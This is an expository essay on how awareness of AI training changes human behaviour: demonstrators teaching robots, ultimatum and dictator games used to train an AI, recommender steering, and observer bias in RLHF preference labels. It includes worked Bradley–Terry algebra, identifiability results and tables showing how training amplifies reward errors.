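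Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task. It still recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing. This is encouraging for developers, since it suggests they can benefit from teaching without a special algorithm to interpret it. But participants taught in a small world with only eight possible answers, and they had a financial reason to teach well.

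### Loops, detours and literal learners

The algorithm may have succeeded only because Ho and colleagues did not let it give any tile except the goal a value above zero. Suppose a participant steps back and forth between an orange and a purple tile before going to the goal. Under this restriction, the best explanation is that both colours are worth about zero, which is correct.

Without the restriction, the algorithm could explain the loop by giving both colours a small positive reward. A robot might then stay on the tiles instead of going to the goal. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, a reward of 0.1 per step is worth about 10 points in total, as much as reaching the goal. With any higher reward, the robot would score more by stepping back and forth forever.

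Systems that copy movements from household video without estimating rewards have a simpler problem, because they will also copy the movements people add for the robot's benefit. If a woman holds each plate up to the camera to show the robot that it is clean, the robot may learn to hold plates up before putting them in the cupboard.

Detours also carried no penalty in the experiment, and both groups won about the same number of points. In a real kitchen, a detour takes time. An algorithm that assumes the cook is just making dinner may infer from her slow, careful demonstration that she does not mind spending an hour on an omelette.

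A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary behaviour as teaching. Ho and colleagues compare two sets of examples of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. If someone draws three even numbers at random, with replacement, both sets are equally likely. But a helpful teacher of even numbers would choose the second, so a learner who thinks he is being taught would probably take {2, 2, 2} to mean "the number 2". Similarly, if a robot's owner happens to use the white mug in her demonstrations, the robot might wrongly conclude that the blue one is forbidden.

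Developers therefore need to know what the demonstrator believed. The cleaner in Los Angeles who narrated his work may well have been teaching, unlike Shoba Kirubakaran, the factory worker who did not know what her footage was for. If a dataset combines their footage without recording this difference, an algorithm has to either misinterpret at least one of them or guess which is which.

Preference labels allow less of this kind of teaching, because an annotator with only two replies to choose from can do little except pick the one she prefers. But she may pick it more consistently when she wants to inform the model. Suppose she would choose a reply 60% of the time if she were browsing casually, but chooses it 90% of the time when she is trying to teach the model. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the estimated difference in reward rises from about 0.4 to 2.2, although her taste has not changed.

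### Teaching as a game with a shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as players in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach, and the robot a reason to learn and then help. Her best behaviour is therefore not always what she would do if she were alone.

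Suppose a woman packs two pieces of fruit for lunch while a robot watches. That leaves 12 apples and 12 pears in the bowl, and the robot then uses up only the kinds of fruit it saw her pack. An apple is worth 1.1 to her and a pear 1. For a single lunch, two apples are the best choice, worth 2.2 compared with 2.1 for one of each.

But if she packs two apples, the robot will use only the 12 apples, worth 13.2. If she packs one of each, it will use all the fruit, worth 25.2. Counting her own lunch, the totals are 15.4 and 27.3, so she should pack one of each.

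An algorithm built to assume she was packing her favourite lunch would infer that she likes pears at least as much as apples, while one built to treat her choice as teaching could infer only that both are acceptable. Each side's best behaviour depends on how the other will respond. A person who expects the robot to take choices at face value should teach differently from one who expects it to allow for teaching, but few people who wear a camera for a data company know which kind of algorithm will process the footage.

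### Refusing money to make an AI fair

The cook and the woman with the fruit want the machine to understand them, whereas experiments on shaping test whether people will choose differently to influence how it treats someone later. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject a proposed split and leave both players with nothing. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). In all five, people who knew their responses would train an AI to make proposals acted to make its proposals fairer.

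An earlier conference paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Each participant responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. The training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" with the proposals. The researchers did not mention training to the control group.

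The first experiment included 213 people after exclusions. Those in the training group, who expected to face the AI in a later session, rejected more unfair offers than the control group but about as many fair ones. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in the rejection rate for unfair offers. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the training group would have the higher rate roughly 60% of the time.

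People might have done this to get better offers for themselves, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group differed from the control group by about 0.7 standard deviations, and people who would face the AI themselves differed by about 0.6. The two training groups did not differ reliably from each other. Both also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4.

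Refusing unfair offers cost participants little. At the end, they received 5% of what they had earned in one round picked by the computer, so someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The bonus in the later session was 15%. If a participant's refusals taught the AI to offer her $5 instead of $2, she would gain 45 cents in a round that counted. For people who expected to meet the AI, rejecting unfair offers could therefore have paid off. The others had no such prospect and still rejected unfair offers, but 5 cents is little to give up for a good cause, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

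Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants also had to guess. An AI designed to maximise its own earnings would learn from refusals that low offers fail. One designed to copy what people considered fair might learn the same lesson more directly. The researchers expect that people would adjust their choices if they knew which method the AI would use.

### Why people refused

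Some participants may have been trying to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The notice "Offer used to train AI" does not reveal what that answer is, but a participant might reasonably guess that nobody wants to train an unfair AI. However, de Quidt and colleagues' opposite cues moved the lowest offer people would accept by only 0.28 standard deviations when weak and 0.75 when strong. A wish to please the researchers could therefore explain the 2023 results on its own only if the notice affected people almost as strongly as a direct request for a favour.

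The picture of the webcam might also have made people feel watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers removed it in a later experiment and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. The failed experiments with pictures of eyes also suggest that a small icon is unlikely to have had much effect.

Reciprocity is harder to exclude, because people who trained an AI for others may have hoped those people were doing the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this with people who take part only once and so cannot benefit from anyone else's training.

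A later set of three experiments, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), reversed the AI's role so that it would respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from other people in a later session. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted unfair offers, because she would be paid immediately and would also teach the AI to accept them. If it learned to accept $2, she could propose to keep $8 next time.

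People rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The results are good evidence that participants were not carefully maximising their earnings. But the refusals alone do not show how much they deliberated, because someone could also think hard and decide that she wants an AI that rejects unfair offers.

Kool himself told Washington University in St. Louis that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, the notice about training made people act on that tendency more often, and "shaping" overstates what they did.

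### Effects that outlast the training

After one session, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session continued to reject more unfair offers. According to Government Technology, the first session lasted about five minutes, and the second took place two or three days later.

Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. A participant might also have remembered her earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or come to see herself as someone who does not accept unfair offers. The explanation matters to anyone who wants to know her private preferences. If she is only trying to be consistent, the effect should fade as she forgets. If her view of fairness has changed, her new refusals reflect a real preference acquired through the training.

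Either way, a developer cannot assume that a person's choices return to normal as soon as she leaves the project. An experienced annotator who chats with an AI model in her free time may still reject the kinds of replies she learned to reject at work, and those choices could end up in a dataset meant to record what ordinary users like.

### The people who read the notice

Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people when their behaviour will train an AI and to get their consent. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested how disclosure and consent affect the data. In one ultimatum-game experiment, some participants could choose whether to let an AI learn from their responses, and could read how it would use them. Most agreed, but most did not read the information.

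Participants who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice produced about the same reading time and the same change in behaviour as a brief one.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that a notice changes the data only when people engage with it. However, people who choose to read about AI training probably differ from those who don't. They may care more about fairness or be more careful in general, and so might have rejected more offers even without the notice. Randomly assigning people to different notices does not remove this difference, because they still decide whether to read them.

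Whichever explanation is right, people who use the data face the same practical problem. If a platform shows every user the same notice, a minority will choose with the future model in mind and the majority will not. The platform cannot tell the two groups apart unless it records who read the notice, and a ticked consent box is poor evidence of what a user believed about her audience.

### What people want to teach

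People will sometimes pay to make an AI fairer, but the same willingness to influence an AI could serve other ends. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and anti-Semitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper. Few of those users can have talked that way to everyone they met, so an algorithm that treated their messages as samples of ordinary conversation would have misjudged them.

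Even well-meant training can cause trouble. In a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article republished by Government Technology, Treiman gave the example of people who drive extra carefully because they know a self-driving car will learn from them. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that always stops might surprise the driver behind it. The careful drivers would not have shown the car how people actually behave at those lights, which it needed to learn.

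People who dislike the machine may give it less data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied contributors to the image platform Unsplash whose pictures became training data for commercial AI. They point out in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that creators can limit access to existing works or stop making new ones. When they do, the dataset over-represents people who welcome the machine or have not heard of it.

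### When the machine might turn on its trainer

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021) tested how people train an algorithm that will divide money. German students played 30 rounds of a dictator game. In each round, the dictator chose between two ways of dividing points between herself and a receiver. An algorithm then used her 30 choices to predict what she would choose in a 31st round, and both players received the division it predicted. Only one of the first 30 rounds was paid, so the algorithm's decision counted for as much of their pay as all of those rounds together.

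All the dictators knew from the start that their choices would train the algorithm. The researchers varied whom the algorithm's decision would affect. In some groups, the algorithm would also divide money between a future dictator and receiver, based partly on the current dictator's choices. The table gives the share of the 161 dictators' choices that were selfish, first in all rounds and then in the rounds where one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver.

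| What the algorithm's decision would affect | All rounds | Rounds with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current pair | 70% | 66% |
| A future pair as well | 71% | 68% |
| A future pair as well, with the dictator receiving half of what the future dictator gets | 73% | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that she receives half of what the future receiver gets instead | 59% | 48% |
| Only the current pair, but with a 50% chance that the two swap payoffs | 64% | 58% |

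Dictators were no less selfish when their choices would also affect strangers. But when dictators might receive the future receiver's share themselves, selfish choices fell from 73% to 48% in rounds with a conflict. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that thinking about a future generation changes people's behaviour only if they risk being harmed themselves.

Each group had only 30 to 34 dictators, so the finding of no effect on behalf of strangers is less certain than it looks. The standard errors give the difference of 2 percentage points between the first two rows a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +15, so dictators might have become noticeably kinder without it showing in the results. The fall from 73% to 48% is much too large to be due to chance.

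Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the receiver's payoff. When the dictator was better off than the receiver, this weight rose from 34% to 51% once she might receive the future receiver's share. When she was worse off, it rose from about zero to 25%.

Simple self-protection does not fully explain these figures. When roles could be swapped only in the future pair, 90% of a dictator's expected earnings still came from the amount assigned to the dictator's role. When roles could be swapped in her own pair, the share was 75%, so she had a stronger financial reason to look after the receiver. Yet selfish choices were less common in the first case (48%) than in the second (58%). Perhaps the risk of changing places made dictators think about receivers in general, including those they would never meet. But the difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and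 is one of several comparisons.

### One person's share of the data

Most AI systems learn from many people, so one person's choices make little difference to the result. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used a similar game but varied how much of the training data came from each dictator. The algorithm learned from the dictator alone in one group, from her and one other dictator in another, and from her and 99 others in a third.

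Dictators made more selfish choices when the machine also learned from other people's data, even if they shared the training with only one other person. Klockmann and colleagues suspect that the presence of other trainers gave dictators an excuse, as in the bystander effect, where people are less likely to help when others could do so instead.

Money could also explain the results. When the algorithm learns from many people, a dictator's choices have less effect on what it later gives her, so she may focus more on what she can get immediately. To test this, the researchers added a group in which the algorithm learned from only one dictator but divided money between two other people. These dictators had full responsibility but no financial stake in the algorithm's decision. They were not significantly more selfish than those whose algorithm affected their own pay, so a loss of responsibility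 explains the results better than a loss of income.

In the group with two trainers, the algorithm learned equally from both dictators and then decided for both pairs, so each dictator had half the influence over twice as many people. A dictator who cared only about her total effect on others would have had no reason to become more selfish, but the dictators did, apparently because they felt less responsible for each outcome.

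The same arithmetic applies to large AI models. Suppose 1,000 annotators contribute equally to a chatbot with 100 million users. Each has a thousandth of the influence over every user's replies, which is equivalent to full control over the replies that 100,000 people receive. An annotator who reasons this way would take as much care as ever, but one who thinks her share is too small to matter probably won't.

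Klockmann and colleagues treat diluted responsibility as a danger because algorithms could learn from people who are behaving less well than they might. But it could help a developer who wants to learn annotators' private preferences. An annotator who thinks her labels hardly matter has little reason to use them to influence the model, so she may simply pick the reply she likes. She also has less reason to read the replies carefully, however, and carelessness would make her labels less reliable.

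### Training from one's own side of the table

Treiman and colleagues found that people would give up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet. Klockmann and colleagues found that dictators were no kinder when their choices would affect strangers. Both results can hold because the experiments compared different things. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who did not. Klockmann and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether awareness of training matters in itself, because every dictator knew about it. If knowing made them more generous, it would have done so in all the groups alike.

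Participants also had different roles. Responders in the ultimatum game received unfair offers, and rejecting them was a natural response. Dictators benefited from unfairness, and a fairer algorithm would mostly have helped people in the other role. Dictators changed their behaviour most when they might get the receiver's share themselves.

People may train a machine from the perspective of the role they currently hold, which would explain both sets of results. The 2025 experiments support this explanation, because responders taught the AI to reject unfair offers even when they could have profited later from a compliant one. It also fits Kool's suggestion that training strengthens the reaction a person already has. But nobody seems to have tested it directly, for example by having the same people train an AI both as dictators and as responders.

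If this is right, the effect on preference labels will depend on whom the annotator identifies with. Suppose she compares two replies to a tenant who asks how to delay paying rent. Knowing that a model will learn from her choice may make her favour the more helpful reply if she is a tenant herself, or the stricter one if she is a landlord. Annotators would then appear to disagree more than they do in private.

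The size of the effect probably also depends on how directly people think their choices will influence the machine. Treiman and colleagues told participants that their responses would train an AI and did not mention thousands of other trainers. Paid annotators know that they are part of a large team, so the experiments may overstate how strongly annotators try to shape the model. But annotators also make the same kind of choice all day and have far longer than five minutes to form habits.

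### Steering a feed

Responsibility is hardly diluted when a machine learns about one person to serve that same person. Recommender systems, which select the videos, songs or products a user sees next, largely work this way. Each click affects what the user gets later, so she has the means and a selfish motive to choose with the algorithm in mind.

Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that her research began with her own experience of watching videos. She noticed that if she watched one for a few seconds, similar ones kept appearing, so she began to swipe quickly past any she did not want more of.

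Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether other people do the same. They built a music player and told some participants that it chose songs mainly from their likes and dislikes, and others that it chose mainly from their listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. What the researchers told them can hardly have changed their taste in music, so many of the extra likes and dislikes must have been meant to influence the algorithm.

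Participants might have pressed the buttons more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues also varied the incentives, and concluded from people's responses that this was not the main reason. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence recommendations in everyday life. Some said they ignore things they like so that they won't see too many of them.

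A user who loves cat videos may skip one because she knows that watching it would bring fifty more. A recommender that infers from the skip that she dislikes them will show her fewer, so the wrong inference serves her well as long as she understands how the system will respond. But if the company uses the same record to decide what to show other people, or to train a chatbot on what users enjoy, it will wrongly conclude that she dislikes cat videos.

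When users steer, the record also depends on the algorithm. If the company starts to respond to viewing time instead of likes, users who know about the change will adjust how long they watch, so the old and new data won't mean the same thing. Users who don't know will carry on as before. As with the consent notices, the company will then have a mixture of choices made for their own sake and choices made for the machine, and it won't be able to tell them apart from the clicks alone.

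Someone who picks between two chatbot replies is in a less clear position. If she thinks the choice will change only her own future conversations, she may try to steer them as she would a feed. If she thinks it will help train a model used by hundreds of millions of people, she may feel a duty to choose responsibly, or she may feel no responsibility at all. Suppose one reply flatters her and she enjoys it, but she picks the other because she thinks chatbots flatter people too much. Her choice is accurate evidence of how she wants the model to behave, but she would have picked the flattering reply if she had thought no machine would learn from it.

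## What a learning algorithm infers when it ignores the observer

If an annotator finds a crude joke funnier than a clean one but labels the clean one as better only because her supervisor reads her labels, an algorithm that ignores the supervisor will wrongly infer that she prefers the clean joke. The size of the error depends on how much funnier she finds the crude joke, how much she cares what her supervisor thinks, and how consistently she chooses. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry rule includes all three factors.

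### The choice model with an observer

Call the crude joke A and the clean joke B. The log-odds of A over B is the natural logarithm of the chance that she picks A divided by the chance that she picks B. With an observer in the model,

log-odds of A over B = β(Δu + wΔm)

Δu is how much more A is worth to her in private, and Δm is how much better A makes her look. The weight w, like visibility in Bénabou and Tirole's model, measures how exposed the choice is and is zero if she believes nobody will ever learn of it. β measures how consistently she chooses and equals 1/λ in the Boltzmann rule. When w is zero and β is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule.

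Suppose Δu is 0.5, wΔm is −1.2 and β is 1. In private, the log-odds are 0.5, so she picks the crude joke 62% of the time. When her supervisor reads the labels, the log-odds are 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and she picks it 33% of the time. An algorithm with no term for the supervisor will fit a reward difference of −0.7 and infer that she thinks the clean joke is better, the reverse of her private ranking.

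The ranking reverses only because the image term is larger than the private difference. If she privately valued the crude joke 3 more than the other joke, the same supervisor's presence would reduce how often she chose it from 95% to 86%, and the algorithm would still rank the jokes correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes have no underlying preference. Δu is then zero, and any consistent pattern in the labels comes from the image term.

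A wish to please the data collector or teach the model would add another term inside the brackets. This term would distort the fitted reward in the same way, but it might remain after the supervisor stopped reading the labels.

### More labels, same error

With 100 labels from the watched annotator, a 95% confidence interval for the fitted difference would run from about −1.1 to −0.3, and with 10,000 labels from −0.74 to −0.66. The private value of 0.5 is outside both intervals, so the extra labels only make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

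Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but this test can't detect the error if the supervisor read those labels too. A model that has learned −0.7 will favour the clean joke and agree with 67% of the test labels, while one that has learned the private value will agree with only 33%. A developer who trusts the test will therefore discard the better model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar problem in experiments where annotators failed to notice that their recorded preferences had changed. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard metrics.

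Hiring more annotators doesn't reduce observer bias if they all have the same kind of supervisor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about annotators under psychological strain, and the same algebra applies to observation. If a share f of the labels comes from affected annotators, and the effect changes their choice rate by δ, the overall rate changes by f × δ however many people take part.

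Shared conditions also make a sample less informative than it looks. In one illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, so the sample provides only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. This correlation makes estimates less precise but does not change the average bias. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators directly, so 0.1 is only an example.

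### Mixing watched and unwatched labels

If the supervisor reads half of the labels, the annotator picks the crude joke about 48% of the time overall. The fitted difference is −0.09, so the algorithm rates the two jokes almost equally, which matches neither her private choices nor her watched ones. The ranking reverses once the supervisor reads more than about 42% of the labels.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Their examples include the annotator's identity and the day of the week. Whether the annotator is being observed also fits the definition. They prove that standard preference learning combines labels from different contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each output by its average chance of being preferred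 over another.

The Borda count does not directly account for how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 annotators all find the crude joke funnier and always pick the option worth more to them. Forty of them like it 5 points more, and nobody reads their labels. The other 60 like it only 0.5 points more, but the supervisor reads their labels, which makes the clean joke worth an extra 0.6 points to them. The clean joke wins by 60 votes to 40, although everyone privately prefers the crude one. If the algorithm could average the values instead, the crude joke would win by nearly 2 points, even with the image term included.

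Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. A supervisor doesn't meet this condition, because he consistently makes some replies less attractive than others. In general, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

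"Distributional Preference Learning" proposes estimating a range of values for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the labels. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, which combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without marking which kind each label was.

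The same method might detect that a supervisor had read half of the labels about jokes. If the supervisor had read all of them, the labels would contain no conflict between watched and unwatched choices, so the method would not detect the supervisor, and the dataset could look cleaner than one that was less uniformly biased.

### Why one observation condition is not enough

If every label comes from the same observation condition, no algorithm can separate private value from image. Take any private values u and image values m that fit the data. For each output, add any amount d to u and subtract d/w from m:

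(u + d) + w(m − d/w) = u + wm

Every choice probability stays the same, so the data cannot favour one explanation over the other.

The watched annotator's −0.7 could therefore combine a private preference of 0.5 for the crude joke with an image term of −1.2. It could equally reflect a private preference of 0.7 for the clean joke and no concern about her supervisor, or a strong preference for the crude joke (3) and a strong fear of him (−3.7).

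Asking for rankings instead of pairs would not solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying how preferences vary among annotators requires rankings of at least three replies rather than pairwise labels. But if the supervisor reads all the rankings, each reply's position still depends only on the sum of its private value and its image term.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about people who misperceive their experiences. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal on 90% of visits and another on 60%. A gloomy customer notices only two-thirds of the good meals, so to her the restaurants seem good 60% and 40% of the time. She will choose between them exactly as an unbiased customer would if those were the true rates. Someone who sees only where each customer eats cannot tell the two apart, however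 long he watches.

Someone trying to interpret a customer's choices may learn more by changing her experience. If a restaurant serves a long run of bad meals, an unbiased customer will stop going. A customer with strong confirmation bias who is already almost sure the restaurant is good will explain the bad meals away and keep coming back. But this test can't distinguish a gloomy customer from an unbiased one, because both recognise the bad meals and stop going.

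An experiment can expose a distortion only if it changes something that affects the distortion. For example, removing the supervisor can expose distortion caused by an annotator's wish to impress the supervisor, but not any caused by the annotator's self-image.

### Randomising who is watching

Suppose the developer randomly chooses which labels the supervisor will read, and annotators know whether each label will be read. If β stays at 1, the developer can infer the private difference, 0.5, from the unread labels, and the sum of the private difference and the image term, −0.7, from the read labels. The image term is therefore −0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2.

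The experiment cannot separate −1.2 into visibility and image, but a developer who wants private preferences doesn't need it to, because the unread labels are enough to rank these two jokes. The image term is useful because the developer may have a large archive of watched labels and only a small private sample to correct them with.

The calculation fails if being watched also changes how consistently people choose. This is likely, since the purpose of monitoring annotators, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to get better labels. If β is 1 in private but unknown when the supervisor is reading, the developer has one equation with two unknowns:

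−0.7 = β(0.5 + wΔm)

If β is 2, the image term is −0.85. If β is 0.5, it is −1.9.

The experiment still shows that the image term is negative. A change in consistency alone could not lower the rate at which the annotator picks the crude joke from 62% to 33%, because greater consistency would raise the rate and less would move it towards 50%. Effort alone could explain the change in the woman's dishwashing, because she washed up more than half the time both with and without her guest.

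Observation might also affect what annotators believe about the model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested the effect of such beliefs by showing some people a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video.

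The evidence is modest, because the final analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. But it suggests a problem for randomised observation. If annotators hear that an engineer will review certain labels, they may infer that the model is unreliable in those cases and choose safer replies for that reason. The developer would then mistake the annotators' belief about the model for concern about the engineer.

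### The neutral-pair correction

A developer can estimate how much being watched changes an annotator's consistency, β, from a pair where neither option makes her look better, such as two recipes for tomato soup. Suppose she picks the first recipe 73% of the time in private and 82% when her supervisor is reading, so the log-odds rise from 1.0 to 1.5. If neither recipe affects her image, β must be 1.5 times as large when she is watched.

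On the jokes, greater consistency alone would then raise the log-odds from 0.5 to 0.75. The observed value is −0.7, so the image part is −0.7 − 0.75 = −1.45. This is larger in magnitude than the −1.2 from simple subtraction because it also has to offset the supervisor's more consistent preference for the crude joke.

The −1.45 is on the watched scale, where every difference counts 1.5 times as much as on the private scale. Dividing by 1.5 gives an image term of about −0.97 on the private scale. To correct a watched label for a similar pair of jokes, the developer would divide its log-odds by 1.5 and add 0.97. For the original pair, this gives −0.47 + 0.97 = 0.5, which matches the private log-odds.

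The correction assumes that the recipes are neutral. If the supervisor is known to love basil and the first recipe contains it, the increase from 1.0 to 1.5 might come entirely from the annotator's wish to please him. Her consistency would then be unchanged, and the right answer for the jokes would be −1.2 after all. Several neutral pairs provide a partial check, because they should all give roughly the same ratio.

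The recipes should also be about as hard to compare as the jokes, because social facilitation might raise β when a choice is easy and lower it when a choice is hard. The method needs a lot of data too. With 100 labels from each condition, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.5 would run from roughly 0.65 to 2.35, and with 1,000 from about 1.24 to 1.76.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in reward models that estimate both how good a reply is and how much judgements of it vary. Doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine either. The paper proposes asking how likely each reply is to exceed two fixed standards.

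Suppose the standards are set at 0 and 1, and a reply passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. If judgements follow a normal distribution, the reply's average value must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. This would determine the scale of the rewards, but the annotator might also hide her opinion of the crude joke when asked whether it is good enough, so we would still need to vary who is watching.

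### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Even the neutral-pair correction assumes that the annotator tends to choose what she wants when nobody is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They separate what a person wants from her "planner", the process that turns her wants into behaviour. If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

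For example, a woman who washes up every night might like clean dishes and act on that preference, like dirty dishes and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and wash up out of pure habit. A machine that tried to serve her without assuming anything about how her preferences lead to her actions could go badly wrong. Whatever it did, its shortfall under some reward function would be at least half the largest shortfall possible under any behaviour and any reward function.

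Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data doesn't help here. Explanations like the three above are among the simplest available, while a realistic account of a person's biases is complicated. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account gives another that is about as simple but assigns the person exactly the wrong preferences. Part of the argument is only semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the computer language used to express it.

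The result concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour alone, so some assumptions can still be more plausible than others. The labels about jokes also fit a woman who shows her true taste only when her supervisor is watching and chooses the opposite when alone. Most people would reject this explanation because of what they already believe about embarrassment, not because of anything in the labels.

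### How wrong the model can safely be

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how far a person's behaviour can depart from an algorithm's model before the inferred reward leads to different decisions. With enough data, the algorithm settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. For the watched annotator, it infers the difference of −0.7.

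An algorithm using the Boltzmann rule will provably still identify the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes her best actions most often. So an observer does no harm in this respect unless he makes a worse action the most common one. But the algorithm will rank all courses of action correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, perhaps with a different β. This stricter condition still holds if only her effort changes, but generally not if an image term is added.

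The stricter test matters when the best action isn't available or might fail. Suppose washing up is worth 3 to a woman, leaving the dishes to soak is worth 2, and ignoring them is worth 0. When her mother-in-law is present, washing up is worth 2 more, so an algorithm that watches her then infers values of 5, 2 and 0. It still correctly ranks washing up first.

Now suppose a robot fails half the time when it tries to wash up, leaving the dishes as they were. An attempt is worth 1.5 to the woman on average, so the robot should leave the dishes to soak. But it will estimate that an attempt is worth 2.5 and try to wash up.

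Skalse and Abate ask only whether two reward functions lead to the same ranking or the same best action, not how far apart they are. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

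When almost everyone chooses the same label, a few people hiding their views can cause a large error in the estimate. If an observer raises the share of people who choose the polite reply from 99% to 99.9%, the fitted difference rises by 2.3. The same increase of 0.9 percentage points from 50% would raise it by only 0.04.

Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss from an annotator's mistake in a simple setting with perfectly consistent labels. If she misjudges the value of one action by δ because she is wrong about what the model can do, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, a 1-point mistake leads to a total loss of at most 10 points. The proof would not cover a large language model, where changing one reply can affect many others.

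A distortion also does less damage if the algorithm accounts for it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating irrational people as if they followed the Boltzmann rule harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked towards a small nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one further away. An algorithm that didn't account for this inferred that the small reward was nearly as valuable as the large one. Similarly, if a supervisor's effect on each label were known, it would cause less trouble than a weaker effect that the algorithm ignored.

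### When the error is harmless and when training enlarges it

The fitted difference of −0.7 accurately predicts what the annotator will choose when her supervisor is reading. The model may work well for picking jokes for office presentations, where employees choose under similar scrutiny, but it will fail to predict what the same employees want to read at home.

Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitating people from learning what they want. For imitation, the reward function need not match anyone's intentions as long as it helps the machine reproduce the behaviour. A robot that learns from a nurse during audits can copy her hand cleaning even if the reward it infers doesn't capture why she does it. But if the hospital uses that reward to predict what she will do when the auditor leaves, the prediction will be wrong.

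Reinforcement learning can turn a moderate error in the reward into a large change in what a model produces. In the standard idealised account of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by

exp(k(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the learned reward and k is how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. The table shows how often a model would tell the crude joke if it started with an even chance of telling either one.

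| Strength of training (k) | Trained on private labels | Trained on half-watched labels | Trained on watched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 29% | 0.1% |

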